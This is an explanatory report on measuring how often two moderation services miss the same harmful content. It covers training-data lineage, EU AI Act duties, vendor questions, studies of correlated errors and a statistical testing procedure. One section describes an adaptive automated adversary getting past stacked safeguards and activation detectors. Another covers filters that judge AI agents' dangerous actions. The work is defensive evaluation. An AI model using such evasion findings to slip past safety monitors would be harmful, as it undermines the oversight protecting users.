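Even a vendor that answers every question honestly may be unable to say where all of its service's training data came from. Cloudflare can trace Guardrails back to Llama-3.1-8B. Meta describes that model's initial training data as about 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, but has not published the full list of sources. Unless Meta has privately told Cloudflare more, Cloudflare doesn't know which websites or collections the data came from.

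NVIDIA would be in the same position with its Llama-based classifiers. It chose and can describe the data for its own fine-tuning, but it didn't choose the data for the base model. A vendor that prompts a closed model may be able to disclose even less, since it may have neither the weights nor a detailed description of the training.

A vendor that says it "shares no training data" with a competitor may mean only that it added no shared data during fine-tuning. The deployer should ask how far back the vendor can trace its training data, and record anything earlier as unknown. If two services are built on different base models and neither model's developer will list its data, no statement from the vendors can establish separate lineage. An auditor with confidential access could check each vendor's records, but those records would have the same gap.

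### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to disclose information about training, but this requirement applies mainly to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the internet domains from which the provider collected the most content, and synthetic data, including the models that generated it.

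A moderation classifier probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if training them took a great deal of computing power. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't normally bring a vendor under the duty either. The guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training NVIDIA's 3.4 million additional parameters presumably took far less than that.

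The summary requirement can still apply to the base model a service is built on. The compliance deadline depends on when that model entered the EU market. Providers of models already available before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024. OpenAI released the GPT-5 models on August 7, 2025, so the requirement applied to them from the start. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026.

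The summaries, though, cover the part of a service's lineage that is less useful for checking independence. Two of them might confirm that both developers used a large crawl of the public web, which a deployer would probably have assumed anyway. They would not list the examples and labels a vendor later used to turn the base model into a classifier.

Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models. The documentation covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it, subject to protection for trade secrets. A moderation vendor that builds on another company's model could be entitled to this documentation. The vendor's customers aren't entitled to the same information about the classifier, because the vendor isn't a provider of a general-purpose model. A company that builds its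 classifier on its own model, as OpenAI did, has no outside supplier to get the documentation from.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary. Llama would probably not qualify for the exemption. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and licences with that kind of limit don't count as open source under the Commission's guidelines.

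Another rule, Article 25, could apply directly to a classifier. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A homework-help chatbot is probably not high-risk, but a system that grades students' exams can be, and a moderation service inside it might count as a component. The rule was originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027, at the latest for uses such as education and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The proposal left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

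Even where Article 25 applies, it doesn't explicitly require a vendor to reveal its base model or the source of its labels. The deployer would have to argue that it needs those facts to comply. For most chatbots in late 2026, the practical way to get this information is to ask the vendor before signing the contract.

### Questions to put to a vendor

A deployer should put the same questions to both vendors and ask for written answers:

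1. Which model did you start from, including its developer and exact version? Does the service use any other model to reach a verdict?
2. Did you fine-tune the model, write a prompt for it, or both? May we read the prompt or the instructions you gave to labellers?
3. Which public or purchased datasets did you use for training, and which did you keep for testing?
4. Did any language model write training examples or assign labels? Which model, for which categories, and what share of its labels did people check?
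5. Which companies supplied human labellers?
6. Have you used verdicts from our other service, which we name here, to train, correct or select your model?
7. What do you know about the training of your base model, and what has its developer declined to tell you?
8. Which firms receive the text we send, and does any of them return a verdict on it?
9. Do you train on customers' messages, or on the errors that customers report?
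10. How much notice will you give before you change the model, and can we stay on a fixed version in the meantime?
11. Can you supply a bill of materials that includes the model's ancestors and datasets, and would you let an auditor check it in confidence?

The sixth question names the other service because a vendor can easily answer a general question about "third-party data" too narrowly. The deployer should also record "no", "we don't know" and "we can't tell you" as separate answers, since it can later hold the vendor only to a "no". If one vendor answers that GPT-4.1 assigned its labels and the other mentions only "a leading language model", the deployer can then ask the second vendor whether that model was GPT-4.1.

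## What have measurements found about shared failures?

A deployer can get answers to all its questions from two vendors and still not know their joint miss rate, which is how often both services miss the same harmful message. Measuring it requires sending the same messages to both services and counting the shared misses. Researchers have made counts of this kind for commercial services that do other jobs, for language models that act as judges, and for safeguards built around open-weight models. The systems usually failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but none of the studies tested exactly the pair of services a deployer would buy.

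### Three commercial services, one test set

The most direct evidence comes from services that customers reach over the internet, much like a moderation API. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed predictions that another team had collected from such services each year from 2020 to 2022. Each service classified text as positive or negative (sentiment analysis), recognised spoken commands, or named the emotion on a face. The data covered three vendors for each task and eleven datasets in all. Google, Amazon and Baidu supplied the sentiment services.

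Toups and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every service gets the same item wrong. For the four text datasets, the table compares the observed rate of systemic failure with the rate expected if the services failed independently.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
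| SHOP | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| YELP | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |

On WAIMAI, a set of Chinese-language food-delivery reviews, all three services were wrong on the same review about 22 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. On SHOP, a set of Chinese-language shopping reviews, this happened 43 times as often. The excess was smaller on YELP and IMDB, where one of the three services did little better than chance. The services also failed together more often than independent errors would explain on all seven speech and image datasets.

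These figures also set a minimum for how often each pair of services failed together, because any review that all three got wrong is one that each pair also got wrong. On WAIMAI, the two most accurate services were both wrong on at least 6.5% of reviews, compared with the 1.7% expected if their errors were independent. Phi is therefore at least 0.43 on WAIMAI and, by the same calculation, at least 0.40 on SHOP.

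The vendors have had four years to replace the models tested, and the text task was sentiment analysis rather than moderation. Sarcasm probably causes errors in both tasks, but a lukewarm restaurant review is ambiguous in a way that a request for shoplifting tips is not. The error rates also include both good reviews marked bad and bad reviews marked good, whereas a joint miss rate counts only harmful items. The results make it hard to assume that big vendors' services fail independently, but they don't provide a phi for moderation.

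Wrong labels in the test set may account for some of the overlap. If a dataset labels a clearly positive review as negative, three services that classify it correctly are all counted as wrong. At WAIMAI's error rates, wrong labels on just 2% of the reviews would raise the predicted joint error from 0.3% to 1.5%, even if the services' real mistakes were independent. About 8% of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole 6.5%. That seems high but possible, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a mixed review is negative. Moderation tests have the same problem. If a harmless message is wrongly labelled harmful, two services that correctly let it through are counted as having both missed it.

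Toups and colleagues also looked for signs of the difficulty effect. Ten people had labelled each picture in one of the face datasets, and systemic failures were more common on pictures where the labellers disagreed. But the services also failed together more often than independence predicts on pictures that all ten had labelled the same way. A simple model with easy and hard items usually fitted the data best when 20% to 30% of items were two to five times as hard as the average. The researchers expected that shared training data and components also contributed, but they couldn't test this because they knew so little about how the vendors had built the services.

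People can also share failures. In a separate test on 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than those of two diagnostic models. On the photographs that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors overlapped almost exactly as much as chance would predict. The sample is small, and two dermatologists may not represent the profession. Still, if a deployer sends borderline messages to a human reviewer, the reviewer may not catch what the software misses.

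### Improvements that leave the joint failures in place

Toups and colleagues found that improving services were less likely to fix an error if both other services also made it. They checked every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, both other services also failed on 27% of the items that the service initially got wrong, but on only about 10% of the items it fixed.

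Between 2020 and 2021, the error rate of Amazon's sentiment service on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the number of systemic failures (reviews that Amazon, Baidu and Google all got wrong) did not change. Among the reviews that Baidu and Google both got wrong, Amazon's service corrected its errors on 78 and made new errors on 78 others.

A reduction in one vendor's miss rate may therefore do nothing for a deployer that already has a second service. Suppose service A's miss rate falls from 5% to 4%, but service B was already catching all the messages that A now catches. The joint miss rate stays the same, but the product of the two separate rates falls by a fifth. A deployer that multiplies those rates to estimate the joint rate will therefore report an improvement that hasn't happened.

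### Moderation services with the same weak spots

Hartmann and colleagues tested five actual moderation services, and all five had trouble with implicit hate speech, which relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs. On the ToxiGen dataset, Perspective API missed about three quarters of the hateful items, Microsoft's service missed 63.9%, Amazon's 51.9% and Google's Natural Language API 35.5%.

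Services with a common weak spot are likely to miss some of the same content, but Hartmann and colleagues report a miss rate for each service, not for pairs. The separate rates still limit how low or high the joint miss rate can be, and the table gives these limits for three pairs. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) is a collection of posts that imply stereotypes.

| Test set and services | Separate miss rates | Lowest possible joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest possible joint rate |
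|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: Microsoft, Perspective | 63.9%, 75.4% | 39.3% | 48.2% | 63.9% |
| SBIC: OpenAI, Perspective | 53.4%, 55.0% | 8.4% | 29.4% | 53.4% |
| Civil Comments: OpenAI, Perspective | 25.6%, 20.9% | 0% | 5.4% | 20.9% |

On ToxiGen, the separate miss rates imply that at least 39.3% of the hateful items got past both Microsoft's service and Perspective, however differently the two worked. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's service and Perspective did better, but their published rates are equally consistent with the two never missing the same comment and with OpenAI's service catching nothing that Perspective misses. Separate miss rates are least informative about the joint miss rate when the services are good, which is when a deployer would most want to know it.

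Some services also did poorly on groups that another service handled well. Hartmann and colleagues measured how well each service ranked hateful texts above harmless ones, on a scale where guessing scores about 50%. For ToxiGen's texts about people with disabilities, OpenAI's service scored 93% and Google's 41%. For texts about LGBTQIA+ people, OpenAI's scored 86% and Microsoft's 49%. A second service could therefore have helped a lot with some groups, if the deployer chose the right one.

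These tests ended in August 2024, a month before the date on OpenAI's current moderation model. They covered only hate speech, and they tested Microsoft's older Content Moderator, not Azure AI Content Safety. For a deployer worried about self-harm instructions, the results show that commercial services may share a blind spot, but not where the blind spots are today.

### Why disagreement doesn't rule out shared misses

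*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested more recent services and found that they disagree widely. The researchers built 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into sentence templates. About 960,000 were hateful and the rest were positive or neutral. The researchers sent the sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general language models prompted to detect hate speech.

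The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 from Mistral's service and 0.417 from OpenAI's. The systems were most consistent about sexual orientation and least consistent about groups defined by education or by a particular interest.

It would be easy to read this as good news for anyone who buys two services, since services that disagree so much can hardly be failing together. But disagreement and joint misses are different counts. Two services disagree on a harmful message when exactly one of them catches it, and they share a miss when neither does. A pair can have plenty of both. Here are two invented pairs, each screening 10,000 harmful messages:

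| | Independent pair | Strict and lax pair |
|---|---|---|
| First service misses | 500 | 1,500 |
| Second service misses | 400 | 300 |
| Services disagree on | 860 | 1,200 |
| Both miss | 20 | 300 |

The strict and lax pair disagrees more often but lets through fifteen times as many messages. Its lax service is useless as a backup because it misses every message that the strict service misses.

Two services can disagree often even when the second catches nothing that the first misses. Suppose both rank messages in the same order of severity, but the first gives higher scores throughout. At a common threshold, they will disagree on every message that only the first scores above it. Some of the gap between Mistral's and Perspective's average scores could come from such a difference in scoring. Average scores aren't enough to tell, and neither are the synthetic sentences, which follow a few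 templates and contain little of the disguise that makes real messages hard to classify.

High agreement between two services is poor evidence that they share failures. Two services that each catch 99% of harmful messages agree on at least 98% of them, whether or not they miss the same 1%. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares open-weight safety classifiers by kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It reports 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairs. Kappa combines agreement about harmful answers with agreement about harmless ones, so these figures alone are not enough to calculate how often two classifiers miss the same harmful answer.

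### Language models that make the same mistakes

OpenAI and Mistral both built their current moderation services on general language models, so it matters whether such models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and the second with 71 models' answers to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%.

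On the larger leaderboard, after allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs did, and two models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

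These percentages cannot be used to estimate phi for two moderation services. Each multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, and the study measures how often two models pick the same one when both are wrong. A moderation service that misses a message can only return "safe", so any two services would agree on 100% of the messages they both miss, whether or not they are independent. The deployer needs to know how often both services are wrong about the same message.

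Another test in the same study comes closer to that. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation will come from the human ratings themselves, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

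### Judges from competing companies

Developers often use language models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges are wrong on the same item. Because the judges have only two possible verdicts, these results apply to content safety much more readily than the leaderboard results do.

The most capable group of judges tested consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from competing companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 test items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the correlation was 0.60 and the average accuracy was only 71%. Given those figures, two of the judges would both be wrong on about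 21% of items, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

Whether judges came from the same supplier made little difference to how strongly their errors correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 among capable judges from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Two small judges that shared a base model and training method, and differed only in the random numbers used during training, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, lower than that of the three competitors. The small judges were far less accurate, and many of their errors were probably close to guesses, which would lower the correlation. Even so, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the size of the overlap can be inferred from lineage.

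The lowest correlation (phi), 0.07, came from pairing a highly capable judge with a small open-weight one. It is low partly because unequal error rates cap phi, here at about 0.49. The joint error rate matters more to a deployer. The capable judges erred on 11% of items on average and the small ones on 34%, so a mixed pair would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with about 5.5% for two capable judges. Pairing a capable judge with a much weaker one is therefore slightly better than pairing it with another capable one, if all that matters is that at least one judge is right. As a content filter, the weaker judge would presumably also block many harmless messages.

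Hossain and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty, using the small judges' results to estimate how hard each item was. The correlation among the capable judges changed little, from 0.465 to 0.467 on the general test and from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety data. This could mean that something other than difficulty causes most of the overlap, or that the small judges' results are a poor measure of what the capable judges find hard. The correlation between the two groups was only 0.07, which suggests that they find different items hard. If so, the adjustment removed little of the difficulty that affects the capable judges.

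Wrong labels also remain a possible cause of shared errors. Randomly flipping 1% to 10% of the labels moved the average correlation among ten open-weight judges only from 0.208 to 0.226, which suggests that wrong labels explain little of the correlation among those judges. But those judges erred on more than a third of the items. A small number of wrong labels matters more for judges that err on 8%. If 2% of the labels were wrong, they could account for up to two of the nearly five percentage points of joint error.

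Picking the better of two answers is a different task from deciding whether a message is harmful. But Yang also found heavily overlapping misses when model judges screened AI agents' actions, so the pattern isn't confined to preference tests. A deployer considering two services that both run on capable language models should probably expect a clearly positive phi, even if the models come from rival companies.

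### When someone adapts to the safeguards

All the tests so far used fixed items, which leaves out the user who keeps rewording a refused request. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an open-weight language model and set an automated adversary against them, which kept revising its requests in response to what got through. They point out that "failing together" can then mean three different things:

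| Question | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Do the same harmful behaviours get past each safeguard when the adversary attacks each one separately? | The behaviour requested, but not the wording |
| Do two safeguards fail on the same input? | The exact input |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Nothing: the adversary adapts to the whole system |

The joint miss rate of two moderation services is how often both miss the same input. It can't be inferred from the results of attacking each service separately, because an adversary may find one wording of a request that gets past service A and another that gets past service B, even though each service would have caught the wording that got past the other.

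As a control for the separate attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the adversary three times against the model with no safeguard and correlated the lists of behaviours on which it succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. Some behaviours were easier to get out of the model than others, so two runs tended to succeed on the same ones.

They then compared the 21 possible pairs of safeguards with this control. Five pairs had correlations above the control's 0.62, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the control spanned a range of 0.094. No pair therefore clearly exceeded the correlation that the adversary produced with no safeguard to get past. The highest correlation, 0.646, was between two detectors that read the internal activity of the same model. Without the control, their common design would have seemed a natural explanation.

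Difficulty explained much of the rest. The guard model, which classifies prompts and answers, blocked nearly everything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed looked separately at the fifteen pairs without it. After they adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among those pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second model that refused more readily, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%. Together with the judges' results, this suggests that a deployer cannot attribute a standard share of overlap to difficulty.

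When all the safeguards received the same 800 prompts, two of them had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The outcome therefore depended only on whether the main model complied. Similarly, a deployer that scores each service by whether a harmful answer eventually reached the user will partly be measuring its chatbot's behavior. It should record each service's own verdict instead.

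The assembled stack did worse than the separate results suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed left out the guard model and counted the behaviours that had got past each of the other six safeguards in separate attacks. From that count, they would have expected 47% to get past all six, but the adversary succeeded on 57% when it attacked the six together. They also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through less than its stronger member had alone.

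Even the guard model's good result depended on the adversary. The first adversary got past it in 3% of attempts. A second automated adversary, which used a different method and made about a thirtieth as many tries, got past it in 19%. One of the detectors that read the model's internal activity showed a larger gap between fixed and adapted requests. It blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the requests that the adversary had adapted to it.

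A determined user may therefore succeed more often than the joint miss rate from a fixed set of messages suggests. That rate describes people who send messages like those in the set and don't adjust when the system refuses. The exact figures from this experiment won't carry over to hosted services, since the main models were small and old and only one of the seven safeguards was a content classifier, so no pair in the study resembles two moderation APIs.

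### Joint misses between current moderation services

Recent studies still tend to score services one at a time. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) evaluates OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon's Rekognition on AI-generated images. OpenAI's service caught only 30.4% of the sexually explicit images, although nearly everything it flagged was explicit. The services' separate scores don't show how many of the missed images Rekognition would have caught.

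Open-weight classifiers are easier to test, but their separate miss rates also don't show how often they miss the same items. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items across several benchmarks and that Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses occurred because its policy covers only four types of harm. From these rates alone, the share of harmful items that both classifiers missed could be anywhere from zero to 34.5%.

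*SITO* (2026), which a software company commissioned to assess one commercial text-safety service, describes independent evidence on misses and false alarms as scarce even for single services. Evidence on pairs of services is even scarcer. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since June 2025 found none that measured how often two current commercial moderation services miss the same content. The search did not cover the rest of the web, and vendors or large deployers may have unpublished figures.

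## How can a deployer test whether two services miss the same content?

A deployer that wants a joint miss rate for its two services will probably have to measure it. Counting the shared misses is fairly easy, but choosing and labelling the test messages takes most of the effort, and mistakes there can badly distort the result.

### The procedure

Suppose the homework chatbot's deployer now has both services, A and B, screen every message that students send. If its contracts allow this kind of testing, it can proceed as follows:

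1. Write one policy that says what the chatbot must block, and decide which of each service's categories enforce it.
2. Collect messages from the chatbot's own traffic.
3. Have people label each message harmful or harmless under the policy, without seeing either service's verdict.
4. Set both thresholds using a separate batch of messages, then leave them alone.
5. Send every harmful message to both services in exactly the same form.
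6. For each call, record the date, the scores, any error and the model version that the service reports.
7. Send a few hundred of the messages again to see how often a verdict changes.
8. Count the messages that A missed, those that B missed and those that both missed.

The deployer needs to set its policy first because vendors divide up harms differently. OpenAI has separate categories for encouraging self-harm, stating an intent to self-harm and giving self-harm instructions, while Microsoft has a single self-harm category with severity levels. The deployer has to decide whether to block a message from a student who writes about wanting to hurt themselves or to give a supportive answer. After that, a message counts as caught if the live system would have blocked it, even if the service put it in an unexpected category. The deployer needs a separate count for harms that only one of the services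 covers.

*Safety-Flag* describes an inexpensive way to check this kind of mapping. It converted the labels of seven safety benchmarks, each with its own definition of unsafe content, to either "flag" or "don't flag". Two language models from different vendors then relabelled 150 of the items without seeing the converted labels. A deployer would do better to use people for this check, since a language model may miss the same content as the services it is testing.

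### Finding the harmful messages

Privacy policies and contracts can prevent a deployer's staff from reading users' messages, as Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard*. They tested a workaround in which a second model, shown labelled examples from elsewhere, predicts whether a classifier's verdict was right. On thirteen public datasets, the weakest of three classifiers was right 58% of the time on average, and the best version of the workaround judged that classifier's verdicts correctly 84% of the time. This could help to find suspicious verdicts, but a 16% error rate is far too high for counting joint misses that make up about 1% of messages. The deployer could instead ask some users for permission to read their messages, or write test messages that imitate real ones, though these would give a weaker result.

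Harmful messages are also rare in most traffic. If one student message in a thousand is harmful, people would have to read about two million messages to find 2,000 harmful ones. Collecting only messages that service A has flagged would reduce the reading, but the test set would contain none of A's misses. Messages flagged by a third classifier would be a less biased source because they can include A's misses, but they would tend to exclude messages that are hard for any classifier, which are the ones A and B are most likely to miss together. A better plan is to combine several sources, such as user reports, keyword searches and a third classifier, with a random sample of everything else, and then weight each group by its share of the traffic. The worked example below assumes a plain random sample of harmful messages to keep the arithmetic simple.

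OpenAI tells customers never to submit known child sexual abuse material to its moderation service, so the deployer must leave it out of the test and should record that category as untested.

### Settings to fix before the test

The deployer needs to choose its thresholds before seeing which test messages get through, because choosing them afterward would make both services look better than they are. It also needs to test harmless messages at those thresholds. Otherwise it could get a joint miss rate close to zero by setting thresholds so strict that the chatbot blocks half its students.

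A deployer that sends borderline messages to a human reviewer must decide in advance whether those messages count as caught. In Yang's study of filters for AI agents' actions, one language-model judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if its requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions.

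The deployer should send messages to the services the same way the live system will. Yang had three judges rate actions in batches of ten, then gave each judge about 100 of the same actions again, one at a time. Between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed.

### Counting the joint misses

Suppose the deployer ends up with 2,000 harmful messages and gets these results:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
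|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| A catches | 56 | 1,844 | 1,900 |
| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

A misses 5% of the messages and B misses 4%. If they failed independently, they would share 4 misses, or 0.2% of the messages. They actually share 24, or 1.2%.

Phi follows from the identity given earlier. The observed joint rate exceeds the product of the separate rates by 0.012 − 0.002 = 0.010. Dividing this by √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96), which is about 0.0427, gives a phi of 0.23.

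The overlap is easier to understand by looking only at the messages that A missed. B missed 24 of those 100, which is six times its miss rate of 4% across all messages. It caught the other 76, but would have caught 96 if its misses were independent of A's.

Another sample of 2,000 messages would give a somewhat different figure from 1.2%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.8% for the joint miss rate. If the deployer repeated the test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the services failed independently, the expected rate would be 0.2%, far below this interval, and the chance of 24 or more joint misses would be less than one in a billion.

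### Wrong labels among the joint misses

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for wrong labels. If the labellers marked 10 harmless messages as harmful and both services correctly let them through, the deployer would count those 10 among its 24 joint misses.

| | As labelled | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 1,990 |
| A misses | 100 | 90 |
| B misses | 80 | 70 |
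| Both miss | 24 | 14 |
| Joint miss rate | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Phi | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Errors in 0.5% of the labels would thus account for about 40% of the joint misses. The services still appear dependent after correction, because they have 14 joint misses and only about 3 would be expected if they were independent. But just a few more errors of this kind would account for most of the remaining overlap.

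When several classifiers disagree with an item's label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using 50,000 photographs that people had carefully relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 28% where one particular classifier disagreed with the original label, and 61% where all 66 classifiers did. The percentages won't transfer to chat messages, but a moderation test should show the same pattern.

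Some apparent misses on content-safety benchmarks may be labelling mistakes. *GLiGuard* reports that ambiguous or wrong labels accounted for a substantial share of the classifier errors its developers sampled. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors on public benchmarks and judged 77% of the apparent misses to be labelling mistakes. One message labelled harmful asked for a plan for world domination, and another asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Astroware AI was judging its own product by its own policy, so a stricter reviewer might well have excused fewer misses.

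A deployer should therefore have people check its labels again. If reviewers reread only the 24 joint misses, they may be too ready to call a message harmless because they know both services passed it. In the example, the deployer could instead mix the 156 messages that at least one service missed with a similar number that both caught, and ask new reviewers to label them all without seeing any verdicts.

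Labelling errors can also make the joint miss rate look too low. If a student uses slang that neither service recognises, the labellers may not recognise it either and may mark the message harmless. The test will then leave that message out.

### How many harmful messages the test needs

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of joint misses. With 24 joint misses, the interval runs from about 35% below the estimate to almost 50% above it. To narrow it to about 20% either way, the deployer would need around 100 joint misses, which at this rate would require testing about 8,300 harmful messages.

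For very good services, the deployer may find no joint misses at all. That doesn't mean the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The deployer can therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound:

| Harmful messages tested, with no joint miss | 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate |
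|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A deployer that wants to claim a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000 thus needs to test about 30,000 harmful messages, even if none gets past both services. A single joint miss raises the requirement to about 47,000. To have a good chance of passing, the pair's true joint miss rate must be well below the bound. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 messages would produce at least one joint miss 95% of the time. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one would still be 26%.

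A deployer who reaches 30,000 messages by writing thirty versions of each of 1,000 will learn much less than one who tests 30,000 unrelated messages, because a service that misses one version will probably miss many of the others.

### Why finding no correlation doesn't show independence

A deployer with a small test may find no statistically significant correlation and conclude that its services fail independently. For example, if it tests 200 harmful messages, A might miss 10, B might miss 8 and both might miss 2. That is five times the 0.4 joint misses expected if the services fail independently. Yet Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a 5.4% chance of at least 2 joint misses under independence, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

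The 95% interval for the joint miss rate in this test runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The lower end is compatible with independence, and the upper end is close to the 4% that would result if B caught nothing that A missed. The deployer has learned very little and would be wrong to report the result as evidence of independence.

An equivalence test is more suitable than a test that assumes the services are independent and looks for evidence against that. In an equivalence test, the deployer assumes that the services depend on each other by more than some margin, and concludes that they are close enough to independent only if the data rule this out. The deployer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it could pick one that the services happen to meet.

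For example, the deployer might decide to accept a joint miss rate of up to twice what would be expected if the services missed content independently. With separate miss rates of 5% and 4%, the limit would be 0.4%. The services pass if the 95% upper bound on their joint miss rate is below that limit. The pair with 24 joint misses in 2,000 fails, since even the lower end of its interval is 0.8%.

Passing such a test takes a lot of data. If the separate miss rates are treated as known, a truly independent pair would have only about a 43% chance of passing with 2,000 harmful messages and about an 84% chance with 6,000. A deployer that only needs an upper bound on the joint miss rate can skip this test.

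### Yang's test of filters for AI agents

Yang applied much of this procedure to five filters that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or uploading a password. None was a commercial moderation service. Yang tested the filters on 1,119 actions, of which they should have blocked 560. One filter was a set of 174 pattern-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI.

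Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. The table shows how the two judges did together and how one of them did with the rules.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges shared 29 missed actions, almost five times as many as expected if their misses were independent. The rules and the judge shared 7, close to the expected number, although the rules were the less accurate filter.

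Yang summarises results like these with a measure called multiplication-equivalent layers. It gives the number of independent filters, all with the same typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real combination does. For two services with miss rates p1 and p2, the typical rate is the geometric mean, g = √(p1·p2), and the measure is

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

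For the homework chatbot, g = √(0.05 × 0.04), or about 4.5%. Dividing the logarithm of the 1.2% joint miss rate (−4.42) by the logarithm of g (−3.11) gives about 1.4 layers. Two independent services would score 2. If B missed only messages that A also missed, the pair would score 1.04, the minimum for these miss rates. The minimum is above 1 because the two rates differ, and it rises as the rates move further apart, so Yang reports it next to each result.

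When requests for human review counted as misses, any two of Yang's four judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. By this measure, the homework chatbot's two services would resemble a pair of language-model judges.

Choosing judges from different vendors made little difference. Pairs of Claude judges scored 1.22 to 1.32, and pairs of a Claude judge with OpenAI's scored 1.34 to 1.44. Yang doubted even this small gain because the OpenAI verdicts came from an older collection that didn't record the model version. The verdicts of a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, were better documented, and its pairs with the other four scored 1.26 to 1.34.

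The good result for the rules calls for some caution, because Yang's project had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing failures in another. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. Yang also tried a collection from another team, on which every filter missed most of the cases and the pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

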